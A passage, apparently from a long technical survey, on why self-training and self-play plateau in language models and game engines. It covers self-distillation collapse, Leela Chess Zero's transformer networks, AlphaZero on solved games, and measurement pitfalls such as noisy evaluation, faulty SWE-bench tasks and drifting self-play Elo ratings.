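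A frozen teacher limits the student once the student surpasses it, while a teacher that follows the student too closely picks up the student's faults. One proposed method updates the teacher only after the student's reward has risen. Another varies how much of the solution the teacher receives according to the student's progress, and it improved three Qwen models by 1 to 2.3 points. Robert and Qader warn that some collapses appear only after several hundred steps, so a remedy that works in a short run may only have delayed the collapse.

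Average scores can also hide the damage. In one experiment, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others even occasionally. R-Zero's challenger narrowed in a similar way when it kept returning to the same kinds of problem.

### Which stops researchers have removed

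The simple models give the clearest examples of removing a plateau. Restoring the original labels and tuning each round's weight nearly halved the error on the air-quality data, where the first tuned round had gained almost nothing. Keeping two candidate categories overcame the stall on mislabeled photographs. In the two-cloud model, tuning the penalty prevents the slide toward guessing, but it is unlikely to take the error far below the level that clean labels allow. The decline of pure self-distillation with a fixed penalty is a mathematical result and still holds for that method.

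The evidence shows that the language models had room to improve, but it doesn't show that self-distillation can produce that improvement. RLVR raised scores on new coding problems using the same starting models and training problems, so SDPO's failure there can't be due to a limit of the models. In SDPO, giving the teacher less information or freezing it made math scores fall less, but neither change brought the seven-billion-parameter model back to its starting level on the competition problems.

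These experiments also compared separate runs from the same starting model, so they don't show whether a better teacher could repair a model that has already lost its habit of reconsidering. Testing that would mean taking a model that SDPO has damaged, changing only the teacher's information, and continuing training for at least several hundred steps.

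## Board representation and network design in self-play games

A network's design can also limit what it learns from self-play, even when the data, software and training targets are sound. The best-documented case is again Leela Chess Zero, whose stall in 2018 had other causes. Between 2022 and 2024, the project moved from AlphaZero-style networks to transformers and gained a lot of strength.

### How a network connects distant squares

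AlphaZero and early versions of Leela Chess Zero used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates each square from that square and its eight neighbors, using the same rule everywhere on the board. Leela's *Transformer Progress* points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, in the opposite corner.

Leela Chess Zero's convolutional networks start with one convolutional layer and each block adds two more, so three blocks are enough to carry information across the board, and the networks had 15 or more. The difficulty is how much information the squares in between have to carry. For information about a queen on a1 to reach h8, each square between them on the diagonal has to encode that there is a queen behind it and that the path is clear. The same squares also have to carry similar information in the other directions. Each block also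 sends every square an average over the whole board, but an average doesn't show which square holds the queen.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024) write in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that such long-range connections matter more in chess than in Go, and that AlphaZero's developers had already suspected that convolution might not suit chess.

A transformer uses attention, which connects any two squares in a single layer. Each square i computes a list of numbers called a query, and each square j computes a key of the same length d. The two are multiplied entry by entry and summed, which gives

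score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d + b(i, j)

Square i then receives information from all 64 squares, each weighted in proportion to e^score. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel, and each head can weight the squares differently.

The term b(i, j) is a position encoding. Without some such encoding, attention can't tell where a square is on the board. Suppose all 64 scores are equal, so the 14 squares a rook's move away get 22% of the weight between them. Adding 3 to the scores of those 14 squares raises their share to

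14 × e³ / (14 × e³ + 50) = 85%

The head now looks mostly along the rook's lines, and the queries and keys can pick out the important pieces on them.

### Leela's switch to transformers

Leela Chess Zero first used attention in its network's output. *2022 Progress!* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) credits a contributor called Arcturai with a new way to compute move probabilities, which made it possible to replace the rest of the network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an output of this kind that uses attention to score each pair of starting and destination squares, which matches how chess players specify a move.

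The table shows the strength of successive networks when they choose moves without search. T78 was the project's strongest convolutional network, and the BT networks are transformers.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
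| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

Leela Chess Zero rounds the last figure up to "nearly 300 elo". The first transformer only matched T78, though with less than half the parameters and computation. T78 also used some attention, since Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 release v0.29.0* (2022) lists it among the networks with the new output. The big gains came later from a better position encoding, more heads, a new way of feeding in the board and, in BT4, nearly twice the size.

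Monroe and colleagues compared Leela-CF, a transformer the size of BT4, with a convolutional network the size of T78 that Leela had used in tournaments, running both in the full engine with search. Over 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the transformer led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo. The games began from deliberately unbalanced openings, which make draws rarer, so the lead would probably be smaller from ordinary ones.

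Without search, the same two networks were 278 Elo apart. Search probably narrows the gap because it corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes. The transformer may also do some of the look-ahead that search would otherwise provide. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a Leela transformer represents good future moves internally and depends on those representations in some positions.

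### Learning the geometry of the board

Position encodings for text and images usually weaken the connection between things that are far apart, which can be harmful in chess. Monroe and colleagues criticize an earlier chess transformer that numbered the squares in a single line and weakened connections with distance along it. The connection was weakest between opposite corners, even though bishops and queens can move between them along a long diagonal.

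Leela's developers let the network learn how squares relate to each other. In their first version, each attention head had a fixed table of 64 × 64 learned numbers, one for each pair of squares. They estimate that this made a network play as if it were 50% larger.

But the importance of a connection also depends on the position. When pawns block the center, distant squares affect each other less. The next version, which the project calls smolgen and Monroe and colleagues call Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), therefore computes a new table for every position:

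1. It compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers, 256 in Leela's description.
2. For each head, it turns that list into a set of mixing weights.
3. It uses these weights to combine learned templates, each with 4,096 entries, into a 64 × 64 table, and adds the table to the attention scores.

Leela's developers estimate the benefit as another 50% in effective size, with a 10% loss of speed. In one head of Leela-CF, the table covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly the king's moves late in the game.

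Monroe and colleagues tested the encoding by training small networks on the same games for the same number of steps. The simplest encoding adds a learned label to each square. The relative encoding learns one number for each combination of horizontal and vertical distance. Policy accuracy is how often the network's top move matches the training target.

| Encoding | Parameters (millions) | Policy accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo |
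|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each square | 3.67 | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Relative | 3.67 | 57.5% | 63.2% | +40 |
| GAB | 4.01 | 58.5% | 64.2% | +83 |
| GAB, smaller network | 2.51 | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 |

GAB's few extra parameters can't explain its lead, because a GAB network with a third fewer parameters than the simplest network played about as well. Each figure has a margin of error of 18 Elo, which covers chance in the games but not differences between training runs.

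The earlier experiment by Monroe and Chalmers supports the same conclusion. A different learned encoding raised policy accuracy from 57.4% to 59.3% in a six-million-parameter network, while doubling a network of that size added only about 1.5 points. Neither experiment shows how much the encoding contributes at 190 million parameters, where a network has more capacity to learn the geometry without it.

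### Had the convolutional networks reached a plateau?

Individual convolutional runs did level off, including test10 in 2018. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training* (2019) forecast little extra strength from one last cut to the learning rate in a later run, test40. The project then stopped test40 and, as its *End of era* (2019) records, started test60 with a larger network. The project enlarged the network again during that run, from 24 blocks to 30, according to its list of networks.

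These plateaus were specific to particular runs, and the project repeatedly got past them with larger convolutional networks. There is no comparable evidence that T78 had stopped improving, or that an even larger convolutional network would not have improved on it. The switch to transformers is therefore better evidence of what limited strength at a given network size and speed than of a plateau that only transformers could break.

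#### New networks on old games

The clearest plateau occurred in a transformer run. Generating games takes the most compute in self-play, so Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on existing games from a Leela run in April 2024. They used only games played after that run's strength had leveled off, but Leela-CF still became stronger than the 100-million-parameter transformer that had played them.

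The student could surpass its teacher because it learned directly from the results of the teacher's search, which covered 600 nodes per move. The old run had stopped gaining strength even though its games still contained something to learn.

The training games didn't have to come from a transformer either. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that transformers trained on games played by convolutional networks became practically as strong as those trained on transformer games. For example, Leela Chess Zero's *Networks and Runs* describes a version of BT4 trained on games from test80. The project's notes on its runs say that test80 began in April 2022 with a convolutional network.

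This is the main reason to think the network was the limit. Self-play can stall because the games are too weak to support further improvement, or because the network can't learn everything in them. If the games were the obstacle, a new network trained on them should have stalled at about the same level, but the new networks surpassed it. They also received the same description of the board, 112 numbers per square, so the gain didn't come from extra information about the position.

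An important control is missing, however. Monroe and colleagues don't report retraining the convolutional network on the games that Leela-CF used. Retraining often helps even without a new design. *Networks and Runs* gives several reasons:

- Training on finished games takes one or two weeks instead of up to half a year, so people can try more settings.
- They can use the games in any order and choose a more varied selection.
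- The network only has to play well, whereas a network in a self-play run also has to generate good training games.

T78's name suggests that it came from an ordinary self-play run, so some of BT4's 270 Elo lead over T78 may be due to retraining. The comparison of position encodings doesn't have this problem, but it found a difference of only 83 Elo, in a very small network.

Leela-CF therefore shows that a network could still learn more from the stalled run's games. It doesn't test whether the network that played them could have improved, since Leela-CF is a different network and nearly twice as large. Retraining a convolutional network on the same games, with the same amount of computation, would show how much of the limit came from convolution.

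### Better inputs or a better network?

Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*. They tried an image transformer in an AlphaZero-style chess program, shrinking it to match the speed of the networks they compared it with. It played worse than AlphaZero's convolutional design. A hybrid, mostly convolutional with two transformer blocks, beat the convolutional network by only about 30 Elo when both had improved inputs and value targets.

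Those improvements raised playing strength by up to 180 Elo. The new inputs include the material balance, the pieces giving check, a checkerboard pattern and a map of each player's pieces. A network could compute all of these from the ordinary board description, but it would have to use some of its layers to do so. The new value target replaced a single expected result with separate chances of a win, draw and loss, plus the number of moves left.

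In separate tests, the new inputs added about 97 Elo and the new value target about 33. The new inputs barely changed policy accuracy (58.7% instead of 58.6%) but reduced the error in predicting the game's result. They seem to have helped the network more in judging positions than in choosing moves.

These results conflict with Leela's less than they first seem to. The image transformer had no encoding suited to chess, and Leela's first transformer was barely better than T78. Leela had also predicted wins, draws and losses separately since test60, so the convolutional network that its transformers beat probably had part of the improvement already. Czech and colleagues wrote that transformers made for chess might do better, and mentioned Leela's experiments.

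The amount of training data probably also matters. Czech and colleagues used just over a million games between human experts, and their networks took only about 50 microseconds per position. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network, with 243 million parameters, on 500 million self-play games. One of its attention heads always attended to squares of the same color and another to the opponent's pieces, so the network had learned two of the features that Czech and colleagues supplied by hand.

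A small network with little data may therefore gain more from ready-made features, while a large network with plenty of data can learn those features itself and may gain more from a design that makes them easy to learn. This is an inference from two very different set-ups. One test would be to add the same features to a convolutional network and a Chessformer, then train both on the same self-play games.

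### Ladders in Go

Go has fewer long-range connections than chess, but ladders are an exception. A ladder can zigzag across the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group under attack escapes. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. They trained both networks on human games, froze them, and added a small output to each to predict whether the group would escape. The convolutional network was right in 59% of cases and the mixed one in 80%.

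The mixed network was also less vulnerable to an attack that gets Go programs to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. In games starting from positions with such a ring, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against the mixed network and 70% against the convolutional network.

More attention did not always improve play. On a small 9×9 board, where Ju and colleagues did use self-play, the best mixed network won 61% of its games against versions of the strong program KataGo, compared with 55% for a purely convolutional network and 40% for a pure transformer. All three had the same thinking time, but the pure transformer took more than twice as long per position as the convolutional network, so it could search less. This agrees with Czech and colleagues' result in chess.

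The search, as well as convolution, can cause programs to misread ladders. Minigo learned to read ladders after its developers changed how the search valued untried moves. When a program fails on a long-range pattern, the cause may therefore be the network's design or the search.

### Games with known perfect play

In a solved game, researchers can compare each move with perfect play instead of relying on results against other players. Chess endgames with few pieces are also solved, and Haque and colleagues found that Leela still made mistakes in those with three or four pieces.

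*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) applied this test to AlphaZero in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, along with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. Every position is either won or lost for the player to move, so perfect play means always leaving the opponent a lost position.

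On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves from the row to the column or the reverse. In test games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero made the right move on every turn when it could force a win. This simple plan doesn't work on boards one column wider, and there AlphaZero got the first move wrong in every game.

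Kong and colleagues tried two changes. One, previously proposed for similar games, gave the network the three most recent positions instead of only the current one. The other added a term to the loss function that rewarded the network for giving high probability to the best moves according to a perfect solver. They left the search and the rest of the training unchanged.

| Game | Method | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves in random positions |
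|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| | Three positions | 0 of 60 | 48% | 18% |
| | Solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| | Three positions | 0 of 60 | 46% | 29% |
| | Solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| | Solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |

The extra positions didn't help, so a richer input is not a general remedy. The solver's moves helped a great deal in Chomp and less in Connect Four, where they delayed the first mistake from the second move to about the sixth. Even the network that played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board made mistakes in random positions, though perfect play may never reach many of them. The percentages for random positions are rough because only 34 to 56 positions were scored per game and board.

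The perfect games show that the network could hold a winning strategy from the starting position, so its size and design can't explain the standard method's failure on that board. Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play gives too weak a signal. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost, the player who should have lost won because the opponent also made mistakes, and the network then learned from the wrong result. But this share was 17% with the solver's moves, so fewer wrong results can't explain the improvement there.

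Supplying the solver's moves is different from repairing a fault. Leela's transformers received no information about which moves were good beyond what was in the self-play games, and the features that Czech and colleagues added can be read off the board without knowing how to play well. The solver's moves, by contrast, are what self-play was supposed to discover. Supplying them shows that this network can play perfectly from the start on a 10×11 board, but it doesn't refute the claim that AlphaZero fails to find perfect play from the rules alone.

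Refuting that second claim would require reaching perfect play without the solver, for example by searching more at each move or starting some training games from later positions. Kong and colleagues tested neither approach. They used one search budget and three training runs per method, and evaluated only the final networks, so the standard method's failure may depend on the settings.

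## Measurement errors that create or hide a plateau

Most self-training runs, unlike those on Connect Four and Chomp, have no perfect solver to check the model against, so researchers judge it by a sample of its answers, a benchmark or a series of matches. Errors in these measurements can make a model look stuck while it is still learning, or look as if it is improving after it has stopped.

Xu and colleagues looked for such errors in their three-round self-training experiment on Qwen3-8B. In some runs, they instead trained the model on correct solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a positive control to check whether the tests could detect real learning. They also ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy, the frozen control. Each version of the model attempted every test problem 128 times.

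### Apparent changes in a model that never trained

Developers often track what a model has learned by comparing one answer per problem before and after training. They set the model to always pick the most likely next token, which should produce the same answer on every run. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the frozen copy this way twice on 200 mathematics problems, it failed nine on the second run that it had solved on the first, and solved six that it had failed.

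The main cause was rounding, which varied with how the server grouped requests. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the answer diverges. On one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for 1,523 characters, but one reached the correct 180 degrees and the other 120. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4 in 200.

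Success rates over 128 attempts were much steadier than single answers. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if its success rate was at least 59% and as unsolved if it was below 41%. In between, the problem kept its previous status. By this rule, the frozen copy lost one problem and gained none. One problem that it had seemed to lose when judged by single answers had a success rate of 89.8% both times. Among 1,163 problems that the model solved about half the time, 18.9% changed status when judged by single answers and 0.8% did under the new rule.

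Scoring a single answer per task can therefore show progress or decline that isn't real. Even several attempts per task may not be enough. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) evaluated one model twice on the same 200 programming tasks, with eight attempts at each. The model solved 63 tasks the first time and 71 the second.

#### The expansion score

The expansion score, another common statistic, errs only by overstating progress. It measures the share of problems the trained model solves at least once, among those the original model failed in every attempt. The frozen copy failed 25 of 60 problems from the AIME competition in all of its first 128 attempts. In the next 128, it solved seven of those 25 once each, which gave it an expansion score of 7/25, or 0.280, even though it had learned nothing.

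Problems that a model solves very rarely make such scores hard to avoid. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.5%, the chance that 128 attempts all fail is

0.995^128 = 53%

About half of such problems therefore look impossible in the first evaluation, and 47% of those then look newly solved in the second.

In one of the seven problems, the model had to divide by 32,768 but usually divided by 32,767. The frozen copy avoided this error once. After training on the teacher's solutions, the model answered correctly in 49 of 128 attempts. Both results count equally in the expansion score.

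Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false gains in a single comparison, but errors remained when the comparison was repeated. Every training run had started with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues could compare eleven such evaluations in 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the false score was 0.176 with one required correct answer and 0.058 with two. Researchers therefore need to repeat the frozen control too.

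Xu and colleagues replaced the score with a statistical test. They pooled the eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked whether each problem's success rate after training was higher than chance could explain. When they treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test found no improvements.

### What Qwen3-8B learned

In this test, learning from a teacher gave clearly different results from learning from the model's own solutions. The table shows how many AIME problems each run improved on, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts.

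| Source of training solutions | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12 problems) | Solved more often (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher, three runs | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2–4 | 6–7 | 25–26 |
| Own solutions with the right answer, one run | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Own solutions chosen by majority vote, three runs | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 3–17 |
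| Reinforcement learning on majority vote, one run | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| None (frozen control) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, the teacher's solutions led to 8 to 11 improvements per run, compared with 0 to 2 for self-training. A regression found that the teacher's solutions had an additional benefit on the rarely solved problems, beyond their larger overall effect. There is too little evidence to tell the methods apart on the ten problems that the model had never solved.

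Qwen3-8B had room to improve on rarely solved problems, so its size can't explain why self-training did so little there. But the teacher supplied outside information, so the result doesn't show that self-training could have made the same gains. The three rounds came to only about 270 training steps, on problems much easier than AIME. A longer run, or a method that writes its own harder problems, might do better. Researchers also dispute whether success in many attempts is a good test of new ability.

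Average accuracy hid many gains and losses on individual problems. Training the model on its own correct solutions raised its average on the 1,163 borderline problems by 5.6 points, but it lost 106 problems while gaining 149. A frozen copy evaluated the same number of times would typically lose 8 and gain 10. For more than half of the 106 lost problems, the success rate fell by more than any problem's rate changed in the frozen control.

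Majority-vote training caused similar losses. In one problem, the model had to write 199 in binary and count the digits. Its successes fell from 104 of 128 attempts to 8. In the example Xu and colleagues print, the trained model still finds the right binary number, 11000111, but counts six ones instead of five. If gains and losses like these balanced, the average would be flat even though the model was changing a great deal.

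### Output limits that hide gains

A model that reaches the token limit before stating an answer gets no credit. On the borderline problems, Xu and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, and the untrained model reached this limit in 16.5% of attempts. After one round of training on the teacher's solutions, it reached the limit in 65.3% of attempts because it had picked up the teacher's wordier style.

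The model's score rose from 55.0% to 61.0% in that round, then fell to 57.7% and 54.6%. By the end, it seemed to have stopped solving 177 problems and started solving 161 others, which made learning from the teacher look like the most destructive method in the comparison. But among answers that finished within the limit, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 65.5% to 70.2% for the model trained on its own correct solutions.

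Counting only finished answers probably makes the teacher's method look better than it is. Hard problems tend to need longer answers, so the finished ones may come from easier problems. But the AIME results also favor the teacher's method. Accuracy there rose by 13 to 16 points with a limit of 8,192 tokens, even though 36% to 46% of answers still hit that limit.

The limit may not explain the whole decline on the borderline problems. The score fell in the second round even though the share of answers reaching the limit dropped from 65.3% to 46.1%. And since the first-round score was 61.0%, many of the answers that reached the limit must have stated their result before running out of space. Rerunning the saved models with a higher limit would show how much ability they had lost.

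Time limits can have a similar effect. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model of that name, reports that the model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 92.1% when given more time. A developer who kept the tighter limit while training a slower, more careful model could blame low scores on a lack of ability when the model had run out of time.

### Too few problems or training runs

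Small tests can miss real differences and show false ones. Tests that count gains and losses need especially many problems, because few problems are close enough to the dividing line to change status. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 249 gains and losses per method to detect the difference they had seen between two kinds of self-training, but a pilot with 112 problems produced 24.

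A safety test with only ten harmful requests gave a false alarm when it suggested that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate by 10 points. With fifty requests, three evaluations of the same saved models showed falls of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points. For another self-trained model, the falls were 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. A team that ran only that evaluation could have reported a loss of safety that the other two didn't support. The larger test still could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 11 points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on refusals.

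Differences between training runs were harder to deal with, because adding test problems doesn't reduce them. Training on majority-vote solutions changed accuracy on the borderline problems by +4.0 points in one run, −2.8 in a second and −1.0 in a third. In the first run, the score rose from 55.0% to 60.5% over two rounds and then slipped to 59.0%, which looks like a method reaching its peak. The other two runs ended below where they had started, so one run isn't enough to tell whether this method helps or where it levels off.

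The usual error bars would not have shown how much the results varied between runs. For the first run, Xu and colleagues estimated 0.61 problems lost per problem gained, with a range of 0.46 to 0.79 based on the choice of test problems. Across the three runs, the estimate varied from 0.55 to 1.53.

#### Signals from inside the training run

Measurements taken during training can also fail to show that a model is collapsing. Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, and all three runs on the harder training problems ended in endless repetition. In one of them, the majority vote was right 77.9% of the time in the first round and 85.1% in the second, so the reward seemed to be getting more reliable. But the second round's update cut accuracy on AIME from 29.5% to 9.0%, and 96% of the answers then hit the length limit.

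A flat score on outside tests doesn't prove that learning has stopped. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, outside scores stagnated while the model was still improving on held-out problems.

### False ceilings from faulty test problems

Some benchmarks contain problems whose graders reject right answers. If these problems make up a share e of the benchmark, a perfect model scores 1 − e. The table shows what happens when e is 16% and each new model fails half as many of the other problems as the one before.

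| Sound problems solved | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67.2% |
| 90% | 75.6% |
| 95% | 79.8% |
| 97.5% | 81.9% |
| 100% | 84.0% |

Raising accuracy on sound problems from 95% to 97.5% halves the failures on those problems but raises the overall score by only about two points. Someone who expects a perfect model to score 100% would conclude that progress had slowed with 18 points still to gain.

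SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has this fault. It consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests required extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests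 checked the repair of three.

If all 82 tasks reject every right answer, then

e = 82/500 = 16.4%

and the ceiling is 83.6%. On this assumption, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% means that failures on the 418 other tasks fell from 10.4% to 3.2%, a drop of more than two-thirds. Taken at face value, the scores suggest a drop of only a quarter.

But models did pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce parts of the original repairs or task descriptions, which the models had probably seen in training.

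If a score of 80.9% included 31 such passes, they would account for 6.2 points, and the model would have solved only 89% of the sound tasks, not 97%. When a benchmark has both faulty tests, which hide progress, and memorized answers, which create false gains, a flat score can't show how much a model has improved. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

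A model can also score above a ceiling calculated from an audit. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so the slowdown near 81% did not mark the highest score that models could reach. To score 93.9%, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. According to the notes on the model, its gains remained after its developers filtered out tasks it might have memorized. It may have guessed what some of the tests required, and some of the tasks may have been very difficult rather than impossible.

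Estimates of e also vary. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. Epoch AI also found that scores rose significantly when it re-evaluated key models with better supporting software and new token limits, so part of those models' apparent limit had come from its testing setup.

#### Faults in the replacement

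OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If all of these tasks rejected correct answers, no model could score above about 70%, yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

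This is partly because some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs. Engineers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken, and for 9.4% of all tasks the fault they named most often was lenient tests. Leaving those tasks out of the broken count would put the ceiling at about 75%, so models must also have passed tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. A high share of broken problems therefore doesn't by itself show whether a benchmark's scores are too low or too high.

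### When a benchmark can't separate the best models

Even a benchmark without faulty problems stops being useful for comparing models once the best models score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically tied near the maximum score, and stagnated when they are tied well below it. Stagnation can come from the models, noise or faults in the benchmark, and better models or better testing may end it.

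Akhtar and colleagues measured how closely the top five models cluster on 60 language benchmarks. Their index is

exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (expected error of that difference)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers classify as high or very high saturation.

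That count depends heavily on how they estimate the error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a benchmark with n problems as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 problems and the fifth-best scores 75%. The index is 0.85 (high) if they use √500, or about 22, problems, but 0.03 (low) if they use all 500. When the researchers used the full number of problems, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their original category (of five), although the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

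The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more problems mean a smaller expected error. The advice to use more problems is still sound, since small differences are easier to detect on a larger test. Older benchmarks also tended to be more saturated, but that trend could be due to chance.

If a self-training run stops improving on a benchmark where many models are tied, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model has stopped learning. To find out, the developer needs harder problems, more problems or a check of the problems the model still fails.

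### Why self-play Elo can drift

Self-play ratings avoid errors in a fixed problem set, but without a fixed opponent they can rise or fall with no change in strength. Suppose a project rates each new network only by its results against the previous one, so a network that scores 64% gains 100 Elo. The second network scores 64% against the first by exploiting a weakness, and the third does the same to the second. The fourth plays just like the first but scores 64% against the third. The rating has risen by 300 points, yet the fourth network is no stronger than the first. If the networks appeared in the reverse order, the rating would fall by 300 points.

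Chance can push ratings up too. In a match of 400 games without draws, a candidate exactly as strong as the current best network has about a 2.6% chance of reaching the 55% that AlphaGo Zero required. If a project tests 40 such candidates, about one will pass, and the rating will rise by at least 35 points even though nothing has improved. Candidates that do badly by chance are rejected, so their results never lower the rating to offset this rise.

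Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, had a rating of about 15,000 on its website, while AlphaGo Zero's had leveled off at about 5,000. Members of a Go forum explained in *How strong is leela zero actually?* that the ratings weren't comparable, because AlphaGo's scale was tied to other programs and Leela Zero had played only itself. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum member called moha replied to chut (2018) that Leela Zero's scale set random play at zero and that luck had inflated the ratings several times over.

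Leela Chess Zero had the same problem. In *LCZero update*, a forum member estimated that an early network with a self-play rating of about 3,100 would rate only about 1,050 against other opponents. The two scales start from different points, so the gap alone isn't proof that the rating was inflated. Judging a plateau requires checking whether a gain on one scale brings a similar gain on the other.

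Self-play ratings can also miss real improvement. If a network learns to defend against an attack that its earlier versions never use, it may do no better against them but win more games against outside programs. In *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, AlwaysHasIt, one of Leela's followers, listed self-play ratings next to estimated ratings against conventional engines. AlwaysHasIt explained that the list could help people spot changes in performance that self-play Elo did not reveal.

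Outside opponents make a rating more reliable, but the rating still depends on which opponents are chosen. In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos noticed that Leela did worse than expected against weaker engines. It often failed to win winning positions and sometimes lost through tactical mistakes. Adding weaker engines to a test could therefore lower Leela's rating even if the network hasn't changed. To check whether a self-play run has stalled, a project needs to test its networks against the same varied group of outside programs each time, with enough games to detect the gain it expects.

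## Plateaus that remain after attempts to explain them away

Some plateaus remain after developers change the data, the software or the test. The most persistent occur when a language model has to judge its own answers, with no program, person or stronger model to check them. The case that these plateaus are real rests on a short calculation and on experiments that changed only the source of the judgments.

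### The gap between generating and checking

Filtering its own answers helps a model only if its check is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q, and its check accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. If q′ is the share of right answers among those accepted, then

q′ / (1 − q′) = (a / b) × q / (1 − q)

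Training on the accepted answers moves the model's accuracy from q toward q′. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference q′ − q, averaged over problems, the generation-verification gap. When a equals b, the gap is zero, and the model gains nothing from filtering, however many answers it writes.

An invented example shows how training closes the gap. A model answers a problem correctly in 50% of attempts, makes a careless slip in 30% and misreads the question in 20%. When it checks its answers, it catches every slip but no misreadings, because it misreads the question again. The accepted answers are then 50/70 = 71% right, a gap of 21 points over the model's own 50%. After training to imitate them, the model is right 71% of the time and misreads the question 29% of the time, up from 20% because the check removed only the slips. The check now accepts every answer,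 so another round changes nothing.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models write 128 answers to each problem and check each answer once. In the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with almost every method of checking. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point even for Qwen-2 72B, which answered 41% of them correctly. This is presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but its gap on them was 17 points, since a finished sudoku is much easier to check than to produce. Smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on sudoku.

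### How quickly the gap closes

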